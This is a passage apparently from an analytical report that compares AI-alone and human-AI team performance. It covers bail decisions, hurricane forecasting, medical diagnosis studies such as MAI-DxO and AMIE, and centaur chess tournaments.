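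The result depends heavily on the extrapolation. If researchers instead assume the best or the worst about every detained defendant, the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. But many judges released almost everyone with a low score, so the line did not have to extend far. When the researchers extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about the rest, at least 87% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

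The table shows the main results. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Alternative to the judge, at the same release rate | Judges who did worse | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The risk score that judges saw | 90% | 78% to 100% |
| A machine-learning model using the same data | 95% | 83% to 100% |
| Releasing people at random | 69% | 41% to 97% |

On average, the misconduct rate among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher under judges' decisions than under the algorithm's. Judges who detained more people did not have less misconduct among those they released, which suggests they often detained the wrong people.

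The comparison with random release has a wide interval, so it is less certain than the headline suggests. It also compares rates of misconduct, not totals. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct. The estimated rate if everyone were released is 14.7%. Releasing everyone would therefore lower the rate but raise the number of incidents from about 13 to 15 per 100 defendants.

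About 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, though the true share could be anywhere from zero to about 20%. Judges' performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for chance, so luck alone does not explain the differences between them.

### What set the better judges apart

To find out what the better judges did differently, Angelova and colleagues separated the judges who very probably did worse than the algorithm from the rest of the 62. The second group is broader than the 10% who beat the algorithm, because it includes judges whose results were unclear. On average, misconduct was 3.5 percentage points above the algorithm's rate in the first group and 1.5 points below it in the second.

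Years of experience, a law degree, political party and work as a prosecutor did not predict whether a judge was in the stronger group. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in it. The stronger judges overrode the algorithm at least as often as the others, and both groups treated the facts in the algorithm's data similarly.

The groups used other information differently. The weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were also more likely to release people whom a court officer had flagged for reasons such as posing a threat to others, although these flags did predict misconduct. In a survey, the weaker judges attached more importance to demographic factors such as race when setting money bail, while the stronger judges attached more importance to mental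 health, drug use and the defendant's finances.

The weaker judges also reacted to memorable earlier cases that had almost no bearing on the defendant in front of them. After a hearing for someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts. The stronger judges showed no such change.

Pressure to follow the algorithm did not clearly improve judges' decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), the same three researchers found that, just before facing re-election, judges were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Defendants' misconduct rates barely changed, and the judges soon returned to their earlier behavior.

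### Hurricane forecasts

Weather forecasting avoids the selective labels problem, because everyone can see where a storm goes whatever the forecast was. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center consult many computer models before issuing an official forecast of each storm's track (the path of its centre) and intensity (its maximum wind speed). They began using new AI models as guidance during the 2025 season, after testing them with partners, according to a National Weather Service interview with Wallace Hogsett, the Center's science and operations officer.

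A human-AI team therefore produces the official forecast, and researchers can compare it with AI alone on the same storms. They can also compare both with a formula called HCCA, which combines several models' forecasts after correcting for their past errors. Every forecaster uses models, so there is no human-alone condition.

The AI alone has predicted tracks better than the team. Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) reported that, in preliminary figures for 2025, Google DeepMind's model beat both the team's official track forecasts and the corrected blends of models. The official forecasts still improved on past years. CIRA's *New Publication*, a summary of the Center's final report, states that Atlantic track forecasts were more accurate than the 2020–2024 average at every lead time.

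In 2026, DeepMind's model again predicted tracks better than the official forecasts in both the Atlantic and the Pacific. Forecasters already had a season's evidence that the model was good. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports the figures, which run up to September 6 and come from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center.

For intensity, however, forecasters' official forecasts were about as accurate as DeepMind's AI model, and HCCA, a formula for combining models, was the most accurate of all, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026).

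These figures are preliminary. The National Hurricane Center's database of official forecast errors, updated in July 2026, ends with the 2025 season. The Atlantic results up to September 6 also come only from storms below hurricane strength, because the first Atlantic hurricane of 2026 formed in October. That storm, Isaias, hit Florida near Destin. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models first pointed towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start. One storm is weak evidence, but it agrees with the averages for two seasons.

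The official track forecasts would have been more accurate on average if forecasters had copied DeepMind's model. It is unclear from the figures why the official forecasts were less accurate. Forecasters may have given too much weight to older models, or changed the AI's track for other reasons that turned out to be wrong. Caution about the model made sense in 2025, when it had no record in daily use.

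AI models also vary in skill, so it would be a mistake to trust them all equally. The European weather centre's AI model beat the official track forecasts in 2025 but had no skill at predicting intensity, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). After Isaias, Lowry's *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026) again found large differences between AI models. Someone has to choose a model for each purpose, but they can do that by comparing the models' past errors. The need to choose is therefore not a reason to adjust the best model's forecast storm by storm.

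Besides predicting a storm's track and peak winds, forecasters estimate how far its strong winds extend, judge whether a new storm will form, and issue watches and warnings. The National Hurricane Center also checks the accuracy of this work in its report on 2025. The comparisons with DeepMind's model do not cover these tasks, so they cannot show whether AI alone would do them better.

### When private knowledge outweighs noise

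An override can draw on useful private knowledge, but it can also add noise, meaning changes unrelated to the outcome. Angelova and colleagues tried to separate the two by training a model to predict judges' decisions from the facts in the algorithm's data. They estimated that if judges had always followed their own usual pattern, as predicted by the model, misconduct would have been slightly higher than under the algorithm for both the weaker and the stronger judges.

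The stronger judges made better decisions than their usual patterns would have produced, so they were drawing on useful information when they departed from those patterns. The weaker judges would have done better by following theirs. They trailed the algorithm by 3.5 points, mostly because their decisions were inconsistent. Their consistent habits, including how they used the extra details in the case file, explain only about 1 point of that gap.

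Much of the information that the judges had and the algorithm lacked was already in writing. The judges generally decided from a report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes and took place by video. A better algorithm could use some of the same details, such as a court officer's warning that the defendant is a threat. The stronger judges' advantage may therefore depend partly on how simple the algorithm was.

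Evidence from other professions is mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite Abaluck and colleagues, who found that most departures from treatment guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, had no measurable justification. They also cite Finkelstein and colleagues, who found that physicians and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know more. Hoffman and colleagues cite Li and Agha, who found that expert reviewers' opinions of scientific proposals added information that CVs and other measurable data lacked.

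In the bail and hiring records, overrides usually added more error than useful information, though perhaps one judge in ten was an exception. A court could in theory let only its best judges override the algorithm, but it would have trouble identifying them. Even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, the study's estimates were generally too imprecise to tell reliably whether a particular judge did better than the algorithm.

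## From test cases to patient care

Most of the evidence that AI alone can outperform physicians comes from written or simulated cases. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an August 2026 paper in the medical journal JAMA, relies heavily on this evidence in its argument for AI alone.

Two of the four authors, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and the research fellow Abe Baker-Butler, work at the University of Pennsylvania. The other two have commercial interests in the outcome. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. These interests are a reason to check which studies the four relied on and which they set aside, though they don't refute the argument.

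### The argument for AI alone

The argument has three premises:

1. Language models already match or beat physicians at five tasks: getting relevant information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic diseases.
2. Where AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, adding a human to correct its errors makes the results worse.
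3. The gap between AI and physicians will probably widen, because AI is improving quickly while physicians who rely on it may lose some of their skills.

Emanuel and colleagues conclude that AI alone is likely to provide the best care in these five tasks. They expect it to be ready for some clinical work by 2030. They leave out surgery, childbirth and other physical procedures that current robots cannot perform by themselves.

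For the first premise, Emanuel and colleagues cite studies in which AI did far better than physicians on difficult cases. In one, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a 302-case subset. They also acknowledge a few recent studies in which physicians matched or beat AI, for example on cases with unusual features.

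They dismiss a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of those studies used older versions of ChatGPT, epocrates reports. This is reasonable, since newer models are much more accurate. But the second premise relies mainly on the 2024 meta-analysis of human-AI teams, whose experiments are at least as old. With newer systems, human involvement might do more harm, because there are fewer errors to correct. It might instead do less harm if the systems explain their answers well enough for physicians to spot the errors.

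Emanuel and colleagues attribute the harm partly to algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust and override an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies on the subject found this tendency and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. Emanuel gave Southwick (2026, *Ezekiel Emanuel*) the extreme example of an AI that is right 99.9% of the time, leaving physicians only one error to catch in every 1,000 cases.

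The second premise applies only to physicians who see the AI's answer and can change it. Even if all three premises are true, teams that use rules to route cases between physicians and AI, or that pool their opinions, could still outperform AI alone.

### Replies from physicians

The physician Robert Wachter takes the opposite view in *A Giant Leap*, which Emanuel and colleagues quote. He expects AI-aided physicians to provide the highest tier of care, with AI-only care as medicine's "economy class". Most trials so far contradict this ranking for diagnosis from written cases. Wachter could still be right about whole episodes of care, in which a physician also examines the patient, negotiates a plan and notices when it is failing.

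The American Medical Association prefers the term "augmented intelligence" because it wants AI to support physicians. Its chief executive, John Whyte, said in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* that physicians have to stay in the loop. He asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room, and argued that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine. Both points concern what patients want and what a physician's job includes, not whether a physician's final decision is more accurate than the AI's.

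Patients' need for human contact is also a separate question from accuracy. Prasad, in a largely sympathetic reply to the JAMA article, points out that comforting patients takes a small part of an oncologist's week and that a nurse or another doctor could often do it. A health system could therefore have staff provide human contact and still leave the diagnosis to AI.

According to Southwick, the cardiologist Eric Topol objected that the studies did not take place in real-world medicine, so the claim that AI may outperform doctors "remains unproven". *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* explains why this matters. Researchers traditionally assess the quality of care by its structures (such as staffing), its processes (such as whether a clinician ordered the recommended test) and its outcomes (such as whether the patient recovered). Most of the evidence for AI concerns processes, but hospitals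 have spent decades improving easily measured processes, some of which turned out to have little effect on patients' health.

This objection applies equally to Wachter's view, because the trials in which AI helped physicians mostly measured the same processes, often on the same kinds of cases. If better scores do not establish that AI alone gives better care, they do not establish that AI-aided physicians do either.

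### Microsoft's test of step-by-step diagnosis

A written case usually presents all the facts at once. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) makes the task more realistic by turning 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into a test in which the physician or AI has to ask for the facts. In one case, they are told at first only that a 29-year-old woman is in hospital with a sore throat and swelling and bleeding around a tonsil.

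At each step, the physician or AI can ask about the patient's history or examination, order specific tests, or commit to a single diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals only what the question or test would show. It refuses vague requests. If the published case does not mention a requested test, the Gatekeeper generates a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant. Physicians checked 508 of its responses and found none that gave away the diagnosis.

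A second language model grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 or 5 counts as correct and means that treatment would be largely the same as for the true diagnosis. The evaluation also adds up the estimated cost of all physician visits and medical tests.

Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) has one language model play five members of a medical panel. One ranks the possible diagnoses, one chooses tests, one looks for contrary evidence, one objects to wasteful spending, and one checks the panel's work for consistency. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. The o3 model alone focused on a possible reaction to antibiotics, ordered brain tests and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO checked whether the patient had drunk sanitiser and got the diagnosis right for $795.

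In the 2025 version of the study, o3 alone was right in 78.6% of cases at an average cost of $7,850. One version of MAI-DxO reached 79.9% for about $2,400, and the most accurate version reached 85.5% for $7,184. Physicians were right 19.9% of the time at a cost of $2,963, and the best reached 41%. The physicians judged only the 56 newest cases, but this does not explain the gap, because the AI systems tended to do better on those cases than on the full set.

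The comparison put the physicians at a disadvantage in other ways. Of the 21 physicians, 17 worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists, although the cases came from many specialties. In practice, a generalist who suspects a rare cancer refers the patient to an oncologist. Nori and colleagues also barred the physicians from using search engines, language models and other online sources, partly because the answers to the published cases were online. The physicians spent an average of 12 minutes per case.

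*Science* published a peer-reviewed version on October 22, 2026, that included physicians who could use references. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO was right in 83% of the complex cases, compared with 36% for physicians with textbooks and online references and 22% for those without. If the two groups of physicians were otherwise similar, the lack of references explains 14 points of the 61-point gap between MAI-DxO and the physicians without them. Microsoft did not compare MAI-DxO with teams of specialists, so nobody knows how much of the remaining 47 points such teams would close.

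The complex cases are also unrepresentative. Nori and colleagues note that none of the patients were healthy or had a harmless condition, so the test could not measure how often the AI would diagnose a disease that isn't there. The Science version added a set of more typical emergency department cases. MAI-DxO scored 80% on these and physicians 47%, a large lead but smaller than on the complex cases.

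No physician used MAI-DxO, so even a perfectly fair version of this comparison would support only the first premise.

### AMIE's simulated consultations

Few patients answer questions in the precise clinical language that the Gatekeeper uses. Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) has to question a person. In *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), 20 trained actors played 149 patients in text chats with either AMIE or one of 20 primary care physicians. The actors did not know which they were talking to.

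Emanuel and colleagues cite results from 159 of these simulated consultations. According to Medical Economics, physician assessors rated AMIE favourably on finding out the patient's complaint in 97% of cases, compared with 50% for the primary care physicians. For taking a medical history, the figures were 85% and 50%. Epocrates reports that AMIE prescribed appropriate treatment in 90% of cases, compared with 37% for the primary care physicians.

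Text chat probably favoured AMIE, because a language model can write long, complete replies in seconds, while most physicians are used to seeing and hearing their patients. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026) removed much of this advantage by moving the consultations to video. On a scale from 0 to 1, patient actors gave AMIE and the physicians the same average for listening (0.87) and nearly the same for politeness (0.89 and 0.88). They were somewhat more confident in AMIE's care (0.96 compared with 0.88), but this difference could easily be due to chance. These ratings measure the actors' experience, so they do not show who diagnosed better.

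Actors are also easier to interview than patients. In *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), which added skin photographs, heart tracings and documents, the actors could see the details of their case on screen throughout the conversation. Real patients forget when a symptom began, leave out embarrassing symptoms or describe pain in ways that fit several diseases. Having the details on screen probably helped both AMIE and the physicians, but it helped AMIE more if physicians are better at noticing unreliable answers, which the study did not test.

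Some AMIE studies gave physicians more help than Microsoft's first study did. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025) gave both AMIE and the physicians access to clinical guidelines. It also followed each simulated patient over three visits, as new symptoms and test results appeared. This is closer to ordinary care, where a physician can start a treatment and reconsider when it fails.

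### Tests with real records and real patients

Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tested an OpenAI reasoning model on records of actual emergency patients. They scored its diagnoses at several points, from the first assessment on arrival to admission to the hospital, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). At the first assessment, the model gave the exact diagnosis or one very close to it in 67.1% of 76 cases, compared with 55.3% for a physician, a difference of only nine patients.

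In Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (2026), Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior authors, said that the team did not preprocess the data at all. The result is evidence that language models can succeed without someone tidying the case for them first. But hospital staff had already questioned and examined the patients and recorded their findings. The researchers said that the results did not justify removing physicians from diagnosis.

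In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), AMIE also interviewed real patients, who had urgent concerns and chatted with it at a primary care clinic. Its lists of possible diagnoses and its treatment plans were similar in overall quality to the clinic physicians', even though AMIE had only the text chat and no access to medical records. This is the best evidence that AI can gather a usable history from patients. AMIE did not have the large advantage over physicians that it had in simulated consultations, perhaps partly because it could not see the records.

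Real patients also bring cases that a system cannot handle. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* discusses a study of virtual urgent care that covered mainly simple respiratory and urinary complaints and excluded incomplete records. Even so, the AI was not confident enough to give a recommendation in 21% of cases. A study that scores only the AI's recommendations would leave out these cases, although someone would still have to treat the patients.

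### When the public uses language models

Without a physician, the process still depends on the patient, who has to describe the problem to the model and act on its advice. According to epocrates, this exchange of information is a known failure point.

Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested how accurately people assess medical scenarios with help from a language model. They gave 1,298 members of the public written scenarios and asked them to name the likely condition and decide what to do, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a doctor. Some participants used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group could use any source they liked.

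When the researchers gave the models the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and the right action in less than 44.2%, which was no better than the control group. The models' medical knowledge therefore did not reach the participants. Tests in which software played the patient did not predict these failures.

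The three models are old and were not designed to take a medical history. AMIE's results in the primary care clinic suggest that a system built to ask questions can avoid at least some of the drop in performance. The participants were also acting out a scenario, so they could not report how they actually felt. But the experiment shows that a model's score on a complete written case can greatly overstate how well it would work when a patient uses it.

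### What written cases leave out

In a written case, someone has already selected the important facts, and has usually taken the history and examined the patient too. The table shows how these and other features of test cases probably bias the comparison between AI alone and physicians alone.

| Feature of the test | Side it probably favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has already taken the history | AI | In a clinic, the AI would have to get it from the patient |
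| Someone has already examined the patient | AI | A language model cannot feel a swollen abdomen |
| Someone has already selected the facts | Unclear | Real records contain distractions, but AI can read long records quickly |
| No colleagues, specialists or references | AI | Physicians normally use all three |
| Only rare or puzzling diseases | AI | Broad knowledge matters more, and nobody counts false alarms in healthy patients |
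| No interruptions or tiredness | Physicians | Both are common in clinics and do not affect software |
| Older models without a prompt suited to the task | AI's opponents, the physicians | Newer or better-prepared systems would score higher |

The first two rows matter most for a system that works without any clinician. Appendicitis is an obvious possibility once someone has written down that a patient's stomach pain began around the navel and moved to the lower right, and that pressing there hurts. But in a clinic, someone first has to ask whether the pain moved and press on the right spot.

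The person who examines the patient doesn't have to make the final diagnosis. A nurse or physician could question and examine the patient, enter the findings and leave the diagnosis to the AI. Clinics therefore still need people to examine patients, but that alone isn't a reason to give clinicians the final say on the diagnosis.

Written cases may also understate how well a physician and AI would do together. In most vignette trials, both have the same facts, so the physician knows nothing extra that could justify an override. A physician in the room might notice that a patient is confused or looks much sicker than the test results suggest. Such observations should make good overrides more common, although the bail and hiring records show that extra information does not guarantee better decisions.

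### Evidence on patient outcomes

Researchers have to follow patients' outcomes to show that more accurate diagnosis leads to better care. Ranji cites a randomised Nature Medicine trial of a language model that supported decisions in Kenyan primary care clinics. The system improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans but had no effect on treatment failure, the trial's main outcome.

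The result supports Ranji's warning that better processes do not always help patients. Many common illnesses clear up regardless of what the clinician records, and treatment can fail for reasons unrelated to the diagnosis, such as a patient not taking the medicine. However, the trial tested AI only as an aid to clinicians, and advocates of using AI alone could argue that clinicians ignored some of its good advice.

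The closest example of a trial with AI-run care covers only insulin dosing. According to Medical Economics, patients with type 2 diabetes in a 2023 randomised trial who used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin reached their optimal dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for patients whose physicians adjusted it. This is a benefit to real patients, but adjusting the dose of one drug for a known disease is much simpler than diagnosing a patient. Reaching the right dose sooner also does not show that patients had fewer complications later.

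None of these studies randomly assigned patients to general medical care from AI alone, physicians using AI, or physicians alone and then compared the patients' health. Emanuel told Southwick that the lack of regulatory, liability and payment rules discourages testing in real clinics. The US Food and Drug Administration has begun discussing whether to assess medical devices based on generative AI much as physicians are assessed, according to Axios.

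Microsoft plans a study with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess. EconoTimes reports that patients will interact with MAI-DxO and that researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent evaluations. MAI-DxO would have to get information from real people instead of the Gatekeeper, but the comparison would still measure only diagnostic quality. Because the physicians would work independently, it would not show whether they could improve on MAI-DxO's answers.

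## Chess players working with engines

Researchers find it hard to compare AI alone with human-AI teams on real patients, but chess players have made a similar comparison many times. Chess programs, called engines, have competed in the same tournaments as centaurs, people who choose their moves with an engine's help. Chess therefore has the longest record of what humans add to a machine that already plays better than they do.

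IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3.5–2.5 in May 1997. In June 1998, in León, Spain, Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which he and the grandmaster Veselin Topalov each used an engine during play. According to *The Rise and Fall of the Centaur* (2026), their match ended 3–3. From 2005 to 2008, the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi and the German magazine *Computer-Schach und Spiele* ran eight online tournaments of "freestyle" chess, known as the PAL/CSS events. Entrants could use any engines, hardware and human helpers they liked, or let an engine play alone.

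Chess ratings give a rough measure of the human contribution. With draws counted as half a point, a player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64% on average, and one rated 200 points above about 76%. Engines earn their ratings mostly against other engines, so these are not directly comparable with human ratings.

### What the human did

Centaur players began their work before the game by choosing openings. They could prepare positions that suited their own engine or that an opponent had handled badly before. *Portrait of Alvin Alcala* (Ang, 2014) reports that the team that won a large freestyle tournament in 2014 included a specialist in opening databases.

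During the game, the human decided which lines the engine should search more deeply. In *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, Nickel (2014) gives an example from that tournament, which he directed. Black could have won with a queen check followed by a rook sacrifice that brought an advantage only about ten moves later. In tests after the game, the engine Stockfish took three minutes to find the check, and another engine, Houdini, took 80 minutes to rate it as even a slight improvement. When someone entered the first few moves of the line by hand, Stockfish found the sacrifice in about half a minute. The human playing Black had trusted the engines' evaluation of the position as a draw and missed the win.

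When engines recommended different moves, humans also chose which one to play. In Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers*, the economist Tyler Cowen considers this their main role. He adds that software can now make this choice, citing a system that combines up to ten decision-making programs and plays better than DeepMind's AlphaZero alone.

Human involvement also had disadvantages. Nickel notes that centaurs lost time operating their engines, while an engine playing alone could use all of its opponent's thinking time. In *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders*, Molina (2014) lists games from the same tournament in which a mouse slip or a wrongly entered move turned a draw into a loss.

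### The 2005 win and Kasparov's rule

Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the first PAL/CSS event in 2005 under the name ZackS. Their US ratings were 1685 and 1398, typical of club players, and they used three ordinary computers. They beat teams that included strong grandmasters. When their engines disagreed about a move, the pair used them to analyse the competing moves more deeply, according to *The Rise and Fall of the Centaur*.

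Kasparov concluded from this result that a weak player with a machine and a good process beats a strong computer alone, and also beats a strong player with a machine but a worse process. *Why Computers Didn't Ruin Chess (And Why They Might Yet)* quotes this rule, which people have since applied to many other kinds of work.

One tournament is weak evidence for such a general rule. ZackS won the final by only 2.5 points to 1.5, and nobody measured the quality of each team's process separately from its results. Hydra, a chess computer with special hardware, failed to reach the 2005 quarter-finals, but a team relying on Hydra won the next event in 2006. ZackS finished 54th out of 112 in the qualifying tournament for the sixth event (Nickel, 2007, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*).

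That 2007 qualifier supports only part of the rule. None of the grandmasters qualified, so skill at ordinary chess was not enough. But an engine playing alone on 32 processors came first. About half of the entrants let their engines play automatically, and these entrants took five of the ten places in the final. If human help had been a large advantage, teams of humans and engines should have taken more than half of the places.

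### Regan's comparison of centaurs and engines

Tournament results depend on opponents and luck, so the computer scientist Kenneth Regan studied the quality of the moves. *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess* (Regan, Biswas and Zhou, 2014) used an engine called Rybka 3 to estimate the value, in pawns, of every reasonable move in each position. If the best move would leave a player 0.3 pawns ahead and the player's actual move left them 0.1 ahead, the error was 0.2. A statistical model then estimated the rating of a player who would typically choose moves of that quality in the same positions.

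The centaur sample came from the finals of the fifth, sixth and eighth PAL/CSS events. The researchers compared it with games that seven of the strongest engines played against each other in the same period, and with games from a 2013 engine tournament.

| Sample | Games | Estimated rating | Rough 95% interval | Rating from the first 60 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centaurs, 2007–2008 | 129 | 3106 | 3078 to 3133 | 3112 |
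| Engines alone, 2007–2008 | 84 | 2985 | 2954 to 3016 | 3056 |
| Engines alone, 2013 | 90 | 3083 | 3062 to 3105 | 3096 |

The centaurs' 121-point lead over engines of the same period corresponds to an expected score of about 67%. But the engines' games were much longer, and late moves lowered the engines' rating. When the researchers excluded moves after move 60, the lead fell to 56 points, or an expected score of 58%.

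By 2013, engines alone played about as well as the centaurs (human-engine teams) of 2007 and 2008. Those centaurs used older engines, so the comparison suggests that about five years of engine development improved play roughly as much as the human's help had. It does not show that a human could add nothing to a 2013 engine. Regan and colleagues add that a preliminary analysis of the 2014 freestyle tournament found no clear gain in quality over engines of that year playing alone.

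The estimates for 2007 and 2008 have several weaknesses. The engines ran on ordinary computers using one processor core each, while some freestyle entrants had far more powerful machines, which could make the human contribution look too large. However, the engines had more time to calculate. The centaur sample also probably includes games by engines playing alone, since half of the finalists in the sixth event had qualified that way, and this would make the human contribution look too small.

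Many freestyle teams had used earlier versions of Rybka, so an analysis with a later version might favour their moves. Regan therefore ran a larger analysis with Stockfish 4, which he describes on the web page *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*. He compared 850 performances from all eight PAL/CSS events with 849 by engines from the same years. Freestyle entrants took 85 of the top 100 places for how often their moves matched Stockfish's first choice, but slightly under half of the top places for the smallest average error.

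Regan and colleagues found that centaurs steered games into positions with one clearly best move. Any strong player is more likely to agree with the judging engine in such positions, so the first measure is weaker evidence of good play than it appears. Together, the two analyses suggest that humans helped in 2007 and 2008, but how much they helped depends on the measure and the engine games used for comparison.

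### A grandmaster with an older engine

On July 19, 2014, the American grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky tested whether human help could make up for a weaker engine. He used Rybka 3, a 2008 engine rated about 3050, in four games against Stockfish 5, which was rated about 3290 and had no opening database. He lost three and drew one.

In *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?*, Naroditsky describes both following bad advice from Rybka and rejecting good advice. In the first game, he followed Rybka's top suggestion "blindly" and lost an important pawn. Later in that game, having lost faith in Rybka, he rejected a correct suggestion and closed off the part of the board where he might have counterattacked. In the third game, he again rejected the right move and soon lost.

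Some of his overrides were good. In the second game, he avoided a capture that Rybka strongly favoured but that would have caused him serious trouble. He held the position for another 40 moves, then grew tired and played a losing move that Rybka had briefly rated best. In the fourth game, he chose an opening against Rybka's advice and reached a blocked position. Stockfish still rated its own position as better but could not make progress, and the game was a draw.

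The match had no AI-alone condition, because Rybka did not play Stockfish without Naroditsky. Based on the ratings, Rybka alone would be expected to score about 20%, or 0.8 points out of 4, compared with the 0.5 it scored with Naroditsky. Four games are too few to tell whether he helped or hurt Rybka's play, but they do show that a grandmaster's help did not come close to making up for six years of engine development.

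### Freestyle tournaments in 2014 and 2017

The Freestyle Battle, a 2014 freestyle tournament, offers a more direct comparison. Thirty entrants each played 29 games between February and April. A centaur team, Intagrand, won with 20.5 points, one point ahead of the next entrant, according to *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (The Week in Chess, 2014).

After 18 rounds, centaurs had won 24, drawn 59 and lost 13 of their 96 games against engines playing alone. They had scored 55.7%, equivalent to a lead of about 40 rating points. A rough 95% interval runs from 50% to 62%, so the lead could just about be due to chance. Centaurs had also played White, who moves first, in 54 of the games. If they had played each colour equally often, with the same scoring rate for each, they would have scored about 54%.

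The centaurs' advantage came mainly from the opening. Nickel reports that 20 of their 24 wins were with White, where they could exploit the first-move advantage. It also depended on the engine they faced. Centaurs scored 50% in 30 games against a private engine that two entrants in Abu Dhabi ran on very powerful hardware, and 58% against all the other engines. Entrants chose whether to play as centaurs, and some used an engine alone only when they were busy, so the two groups may have differed in more than human help.

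Writers often claim that engines had overtaken centaurs by 2017. *The Rise and Fall of the Centaur* bases this claim on the Ultimate Challenge, an online tournament that year with $20,000 in prizes, in which an engine called Zor finished first and the best centaur third. A player posted the available figures on a chess forum after 20 rounds (Ozymandias, in *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*). The table shows the leaders among those who had played all 20 games, with wins and draws calculated from the posted points and draw rates.

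| Entrant | Played as | Wins | Draws | Losses | Performance rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zor | Engine | 3 | 17 | 0 | 2600 |
| Soloman | Engine | 3 | 17 | 0 | 2594 |
| Thomas_A_Anderson | Centaur | 2 | 18 | 0 | 2589 |
| EtaoinShrdlu | Centaur | 2 | 18 | 0 | 2588 |

Zor was one win ahead of the best centaurs. After 12 rounds, Ozymandias noted that Zor was the only leading entrant to have faced two opponents rated more than 200 points lower, and that one of them had repeated an opening line that had lost a game four rounds earlier. Ozymandias also found eight mistakes in the organisers' records of who had played as a centaur, and adjusted some results to remove errors such as mouse slips.

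The participants did not conclude that engines were better. In the later thread *$20,000 ICUC*, the programmer Thomas Zipproth wrote that most wins came from errors in prepared openings or against a few weak entrants. Ozymandias replied that a centaur still played better than an engine, but by so little that the choice was "more a question of style than one of strength."

The 2017 tournament is therefore weak evidence that engines alone had become better than centaurs, and stronger evidence that the difference had become too small to see in the results.

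### Correspondence chess

Correspondence players have days to think about each move, far longer than in freestyle chess, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets them use engines. Almost every top-level game in its tournaments is now a draw.

The 34th world championship final began on December 20, 2024. By August 23, 2026, 54% of the games had ended, all in draws (Tani, 2026, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). Some of the remaining games may still produce a winner, because players often agree to a draw early in a balanced game but play on when one side has a chance to win.

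Results in correspondence chess were very different before strong engines. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world final, recalls that Hans Berliner won the fifth with 12 more wins than losses. Edwards needed only two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from an opponent's clerical error.

Wolff Morrow, then ranked ninth in the United States, told Nastasio (2018), in *Talking modern correspondence chess*, that he plays out the engine's plans, goes back to look for alternatives and has the engine examine his own ideas. He was still using a computer from 2008, and he thought that copying an engine on a powerful machine could earn a fairly good rating but would not take anyone to the top. A reader replied that chess knowledge is largely irrelevant to centaurs (human-engine teams), and pointed out that Anson Williams, who led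 the winning freestyle team in 2014, was rated only 1600.

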